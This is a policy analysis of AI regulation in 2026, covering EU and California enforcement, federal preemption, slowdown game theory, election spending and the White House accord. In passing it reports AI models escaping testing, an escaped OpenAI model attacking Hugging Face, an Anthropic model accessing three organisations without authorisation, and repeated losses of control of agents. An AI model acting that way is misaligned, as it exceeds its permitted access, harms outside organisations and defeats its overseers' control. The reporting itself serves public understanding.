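The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. The companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient.

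This is a modest achievement for the Act, since a regulator with no legal powers would have had to accept the documents it was given. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents, so a company that challenged a stronger measure might win in court. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

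California took stronger action, but mainly under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, accusing OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about them and obstructing his investigation. The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate advanced AI.

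OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The suit supports one claim made by advocates of permissionless innovation, that existing law can reach AI companies without a special statute. But it was filed after the attack, and a nuisance case cannot undo a catastrophe. Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack, according to a statement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

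The size of the penalties helps explain why a prosecutor might look beyond SB 53. Suppose a hypothetical company with $20 billion in turnover can gain $50 million by skipping an assessment and releasing a model a month early, and expects a 50% chance of a fine. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation is at most 50% × $1 million, or $500,000, so the company would profit from breaking the law. Under the AI Act, a fine above $100 million, which is one-sixth of the maximum, would remove the incentive. Bad publicity could also discourage the company from breaking either law, but the company might doubt that the AI Office would ever impose so large a fine.

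### Has conduct changed, or risk fallen?

The best evidence of changed conduct would be a company that delayed a release, added a safeguard or improved its security because a law required it, but no such case is publicly documented. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of the start of California's investigation, even though its own assessment gave the model the highest rating for cyber risk, meaning it can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models, which ARI described, came from the Trump administration, not from these laws.

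These laws may have led to less visible improvements. The European Commission says its dialogues with developers have aimed to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the dialogues have done so. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The scandal is a more likely cause of that change than the law, and a company that supports stricter rules hasn't necessarily adopted stricter practices.

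It is even harder to find out whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen. Nobody measured it before the laws took effect, and models became much more capable during the same period. Counting incidents would not settle the question, because the count also depends on how well companies monitor their models. The 80 losses of control at OpenAI show that the danger persisted after SB 53 took effect, but not whether there would have been more without the law.

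Supporters can fairly object that reduced risk is too demanding a test for a law less than a year old. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and make sure it is told about serious incidents. If the law is meant to inform better laws, the state's next decisions are a better test of it than reduced risk.

California made its first recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations go well beyond SB 53, and in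 some respects beyond the bill that Newsom vetoed. The governor's office justified them by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the best-known of these incidents.

### The threat of preemption

A federal law could suspend the state laws before anyone learns whether they work. Congress has considered such preemption several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the attempt in a letter (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without preemption.

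President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage other states from passing similar laws.

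A more substantial proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page draft from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use or deploy them.

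In return, the country would get federal rules similar to SB 53. Developers with revenue over $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the security of their models and the dangers of internal use. The draft also included standards for audits and whistleblower protection. According to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would help enforce the new standards.

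The draft would have been stronger than SB 53 in some respects, because it required an outside audit and its fines grew with each day of delay. Under the draft, the company in the example above could owe $1 million a day, or $30 million for the month. With a 50% chance of a fine, the expected cost would be $15 million, still less than the $50 million gain but 30 times as much as under SB 53.

There are other good reasons to want a single national law. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so 50 different sets of development rules could be expensive to follow without making anyone safer. California's legislature also makes decisions that affect people in other states who cannot vote for its members. The federal government can better assess some of the worst dangers because it has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. A three-year limit would force Congress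 to reconsider the arrangement.

Opponents objected mainly to preemption, not to the federal duties. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft would turn the current "floor" on state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling". A floor is a minimum standard that states can add to, whereas a ceiling would stop them from going further even if they discovered a new danger. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

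ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains why a state law can be a poor model for a federal one. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can correct a mistake in SB 53 fairly quickly. Congress is much slower. If it copied a state law and blocked the states from improving on it, the country would keep the law's weaknesses and lose the easiest way to fix them. ARI also wanted any federal law to prohibit the release of models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

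Events after June strengthened this objection. SB 53's reporting gap became obvious about seven months after the law took effect, and within another four months California officials had proposed a fix. Several of their recommendations, such as limits on recursive self-improvement, directly concern AI development. The draft would probably have blocked them for three years, a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

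The draft also failed to satisfy many of the groups it was meant to reconcile. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November, so the state laws remained in force.

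## What do the strategies assume about AI companies?

Transparency laws such as SB 53 assume that developers know more about their models than officials do, and will share what they know. Plans for a coordinated slowdown assume that companies want to slow down but would lose too much by doing it alone. Awareness campaigners assume that public pressure can influence policy more than the companies' money does. The evidence from 2026 supports each assumption only in part. Companies disclosed a good deal, but often late. Some of their leaders asked for a slowdown, though not for a halt. The industry's election spending achieved very little, but a national swing to the Democrats may explain that better than public concern about AI.

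### Do companies know the dangers, and do they disclose them?

Developers usually understand their models better than anyone else, but they don't always know what the models have done. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. A lawsuit revealed to the public that OpenAI had lost control of its agents over 80 times.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a late-November Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed part of this a few days later. The episode supports protecting whistleblowers more than it supports relying on companies' own reports.

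Companies volunteer some alarming findings. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. But such an announcement also advertises how capable the models are, and a company has less reason to publicise a failure of its own safeguards.

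Embedded evaluators, independent specialists with roughly the access of an employee, could reduce this dependence on goodwill. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and the company has since begun working with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require them at every frontier developer. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described.

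Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between these evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and a nonprofit evaluator has no such power. It can still discover a problem that the company missed or hid, but somebody else has to act on it.

### Why would companies race if they would all rather slow down?

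Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented. The first in each pair shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
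| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together (a payoff of 6 each) than race each other (2 each). But if B slows down, A can get 8 instead of 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race.

Trust doesn't solve this problem, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down. A fine of 3 for racing would solve it by reducing A's payoff from racing from 8 to 5 if B slows down and from 2 to −1 if B races, which would make slowing down the better choice in both cases. The fine would have to be above 2 if the regulator caught every offender, and above 4 if it caught only half of them.

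The problem is easier to solve if racing alone is dangerous for the company that does it. Suppose A's payoff from racing alone falls from 8 to 5 because A might lose control of its own model. A would then prefer to slow down if B did, and would race only if it expected B to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If p is the chance that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 6p if it slows down and 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, if it races. A should therefore slow down if p is above two-thirds. Reliable inspections could raise p above that level without any fines.

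More competitors make trust harder. If company A has five rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is too low for A to slow down if one rival that keeps racing would be enough to ruin the arrangement.

Some of the companies' statements fit the stag hunt. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei's more recent view, that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A government needs inspectors in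 either case, but it also needs penalties if it believes the companies face a prisoner's dilemma.

A national law would change incentives only for the companies it covers. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that foreign competition matters, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

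Amodei also thinks competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. In the table, this would raise the payoff for slowing down, because a careful company would attract better staff. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and the effect is probably strongest for practices that require little sacrifice. He accepts that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

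### Do the companies really want to slow down?

The Hugging Face attack seems to have changed some minds. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Researchers at OpenAI signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and by the end of November the heads of several leading developers had publicly called for limits.

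Some critics doubt that these calls are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's proposal "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

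OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a political network that wants light regulation. Brockman later co-wrote a memo with Altman supporting shared limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since the network also supports a single national AI framework, but politicians could reasonably wonder which position OpenAI will lobby for.

Even executives who favor slowing AI development don't want to halt it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Companies may therefore accept a slowdown in principle but resist one that is long enough to satisfy people who fear extinction.

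### What can one company achieve alone?

Anthropic acted alone when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic continued its other research, so the later training run can presumably use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

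Restrictions on how a company uses its models may matter more. Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project modelled both:

| Waiting period | Median delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
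|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are based on two assumptions. The first is that the 14-day wait continues throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The second, which Lifland calls generous, is that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

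All these estimates come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. His group wants an early pause in AI research, so it has a reason to consider smaller measures inadequate. But it called one of them, the 14-day wait, "non-negligible".

A short delay could still be useful if the company used it to improve security. Adler made this point in September about earlier temporary slowdowns, adding that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The delay could also show other companies that restraint is possible. But Fudan University summarises an argument that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

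### Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

It is easiest to judge a voluntary commitment if it names a definite action and somebody outside the company can confirm that the company took it. Recent promises differ a great deal in this respect:

| Commitment | Can outsiders check it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Yes | Work has begun |
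| Anthropic will delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Mostly, with the evaluators' help | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new models to develop better ones | Only with access to internal records | Too early to judge |
| Leading developers will police themselves under a White House accord | Difficult | VandeHei and Allen saw "no real enforcement" |
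| Anthropic will stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely | No, because the test is the company's own belief | Anthropic has not reached that conclusion |

Companies seem to keep promises to publish something or let outsiders in more reliably than promises to hold back. Most leading developers have published the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. But Americans for Responsible Innovation says the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises, and the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of ignoring the risk tiers in its own framework. Both organisations campaign for stricter oversight, and OpenAI denies breaking the law.

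This pattern matches the payoff table. A company loses little by publishing a document, whatever its competitors do. It loses the most by holding back a model when a competitor is about to release one, which is also when its promise to hold back matters most.

### Can public pressure outweigh the industry's money?

Much of the AI money in American elections goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, the same amount as the Brockmans. The network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

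The network copied a strategy that had worked for cryptocurrency companies. Piper (2026) recounts in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, and probably made other politicians afraid to regulate crypto. A threat like this is cheap when it works, because the industry doesn't have to spend money opposing politicians who keep quiet.

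But the AI industry was divided. A rival network called Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received money from Amodei and other Anthropic staff. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. That restriction may have had a limited effect, since donations for other purposes let a nonprofit spend more of its remaining money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter of 2026.

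By Gage's count, groups that favoured more regulation had spent $44.4 million on the elections by 6 November, while groups that favoured less had spent $27.9 million. The elections were a poor test of whether public pressure can overcome corporate money, because supporters of regulation spent more and some of their money came from people at an AI company.

### The Bores race

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs on the safety side spent $19 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

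If Leading the Future aimed to punish a legislator for regulating AI, it succeeded. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to warn them that it would target anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted to assure them of its support. An ambitious legislator might reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI safety bill is risky.

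Supporters of regulation think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also pointed out that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Piper, writing the day before the vote, argued that the crypto strategy works only on issues that voters ignore, and that Americans were starting to care intensely about AI.

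It is hard to tell how much of Bores's rise came from a backlash. His allies spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so their advertising may have helped him more than the attacks did. Calvin and Kovacevich drew opposite lessons. Kovacevich's was that Public First had failed to elect a prominent champion of regulation despite its money. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to support Lasher, who was already the favourite.

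The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, because both leading candidates supported it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either side. Leading the Future had spent $8 million, but the winning congressional candidate wanted to regulate AI.

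### The November results

After the primaries, the industry mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| Group | Aim | Result in November |
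|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost all three competitive races it entered, but won in safe seats |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates they consider too close to the AI industry | All 11 of their targets lost |

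Leading the Future spent its largest sum, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now be able to write federal laws.

These results may not be a victory for public pressure, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and nine of the ten people defeated were Republicans. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is counted twice among the 11 defeated targets because both groups opposed him.

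Public First's record is the clearest sign that party mattered more than AI policy. It supported candidates from both parties for the same reason, and their results mostly followed the national swing. Crypto's experience also weakens Piper's explanation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in 2026, more than Fairshake had spent to remove him. Brown won anyway, although voters had probably not come to care strongly about crypto in those two years.

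White also explains why a super PAC's overall win rate means little. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Small donations to candidates who are sure to win raise the overall rate and may earn some gratitude.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and concludes that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of local costs rather than catastrophic risk.

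The AI industry can lose elections and still influence laws. Lobbyists helped narrow SB 53 when few voters were paying attention, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with over $20 million unspent. Its supporters are already preparing for 2028.

### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that large firms shape rules to their own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He said such rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

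The arithmetic supports him if a rule covers every company. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. A firm that customises dozens of models for different clients would be even worse off if it had to assess each one separately.

Size thresholds are the most direct answer to the problem Sacks describes. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the start-up would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue. Anthropic's own framework has a similar exemption. A threshold creates a sudden cost for a growing company that crosses it, but that is a much smaller problem.

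Amodei's proposed waiting period is also poorly suited to protecting a market leader, because it would most burden companies that use their best models to build better ones and wouldn't burden a small business that only adapts an existing model. It could still preserve the leaders' advantage if it slowed their closest competitors equally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. His company's interest in the rules is a good reason to examine their details, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Opponents have interests too. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, for example, invests in technology companies that stricter rules might affect.

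Regulatory capture can also happen without high compliance costs. Large companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so they can influence how an agency defines an adequate test even when size thresholds exempt small companies. Independent evaluators and better-paid government experts might reduce this influence.

Size thresholds can also miss a small company's dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about models that anyone can download and modify. Government-funded testing would let officials examine a small company's riskiest model without making the company pay for the audit.

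## Did the alarm of 2026 produce binding rules?

The alarm of 2026 did not produce a federal law on advanced AI. By early December, its main result in Washington was an accord that AI companies could ignore without penalty. The year is still the best test so far of combining public awareness with regulation, because serious incidents, warnings from the companies, rising public concern and a national election all came within five months.

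### The summer's incidents

Politicians responded quickly to the July attack on Hugging Face. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, identifies the escaped model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

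Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed stricter rules as the summer went on. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes a bill he planned to introduce on 21 July. It would have required government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but left incident reporting voluntary. By late September he was proposing to make reporting compulsory. The Hugging Face attack is a likely reason for the change, since OpenAI had learned of it only from the victim.

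The federal government had already shown in June that it could stop a model without an AI law. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House used export control laws to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. Five Democratic senators then demanded an explanation of the administration's "opaque standards", according to Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The ban was the year's toughest federal action against a model, and it came before the Hugging Face attack.

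### The employees' letter

In a letter published on 28 July called *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

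The letter asked the government to make sure a slowdown would be possible later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This is close to Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality". Not asking for an immediate slowdown probably made the letter easier to sign, as with the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. But the letter was more specific than that statement, because it named a government and gave it something to build.

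### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the leading companies to slow down together, democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and the United States to negotiate with authoritarian countries, including China. He also asked for an antitrust waiver, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Without one, a court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as illegal collusion.

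If AI shows no sign of the forecast ability by September 2027, critics will find Amodei's next warning easier to dismiss. But he predicted that AI might be able to do this, not that it would, so people could still disagree about whether he was right.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that they agreed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a post, published days before the essay, in which OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and for shared ways to decide when development should slow or stop.

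Industry leaders disagreed about slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers trained fewer models. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because safety work has "significant costs".

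### The president's rejection

Trump responded on 13 September at his resort in Ireland. He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He added that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he called the concerns a hoax in a live phone call with Huang.

Trump and his adviser David Sacks both distrusted the executives, but for nearly opposite reasons that could hardly both be right. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture, which would mean seeking rules that secured Anthropic's lead.

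Sacks argued more convincingly that companies frightened by their own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they had a selfish reason to do so because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. That argument holds for a company's most dangerous models, but it does not answer Amodei's claim that one company acting alone would not be enough, since its competitors could carry on.

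### The accord of 29 September

Trump then invited the executives to the White House, where they signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary plan under which each company would:

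- adopt "robust internal controls";
- have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors.

The accord stated that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it.

The accord calls for an outside audit, which California's SB 53 does not. But SB 53 is a law, and a company that breaks it can be fined. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, whose members answer to shareholders. Trump argued that the companies would police one another because a disaster would threaten their businesses. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) noted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the accord's scope and enforcement remained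 unclear.

The companies had also already taken or promised some of the steps. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on the internet, thought only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the reported steps required a company to slow down, which helps explain how Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign. Amodei said that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

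### Did one senator block a safety bill that day?

On 29 September, one senator blocked an attempt to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews by a shortcut, which did not stop it from passing by other means. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms that Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent and that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) explains that this procedure fails if any senator objects.

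The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to implement safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

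Only one senator needed to object, so Cruz's objection does not show that the other 99 supported the bill. The bill, which did not yet have a number, could still go through a committee and a normal vote. But that route takes time, and opponents can usually force a bill's supporters to find 60 votes.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges", but he did not reject regulation outright. Anthropic's framework had included a similar safeguard against abuse by officials, so a compromise on this point seems possible. Cruz also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. That was probably a bigger obstacle, because many supporters of strict rules oppose preempting state laws.

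Warner's bill was one of many. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in mid-September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The main safety proposals in the Senate came from both parties:

| Proposal | Main aim | What happened by early October |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from Senate negotiators | A duty of care for developers, power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws | No agreement |
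| John Kennedy (Republican), AI Emergency Button Act | A "kill switch" | Failed to get unanimous consent |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI safety | No vote |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | A ban on superintelligence | No vote |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz (Democrats) | A safety board and review before release | Failed to get unanimous consent |

The negotiators' draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* was surprisingly strong for a proposal with Republican involvement. It was probably the bill on catastrophic risk that Cruz was discussing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill most likely to advance that year should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall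 out in Senate* that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will take over in January. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, even though AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. A month before the vote, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that technology industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

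Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election. This is weak evidence that investors expected strict safety laws, because they had other worries, including financing and the returns on AI spending, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*.

The president can still veto any bill. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londoño, 2026) argues that this makes light regulation the realistic choice. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that prefers light regulation anyway, but the vote counts support the argument. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, so a gain of a little over 40 leaves them roughly 30 votes short. They would also need many Republican senators.

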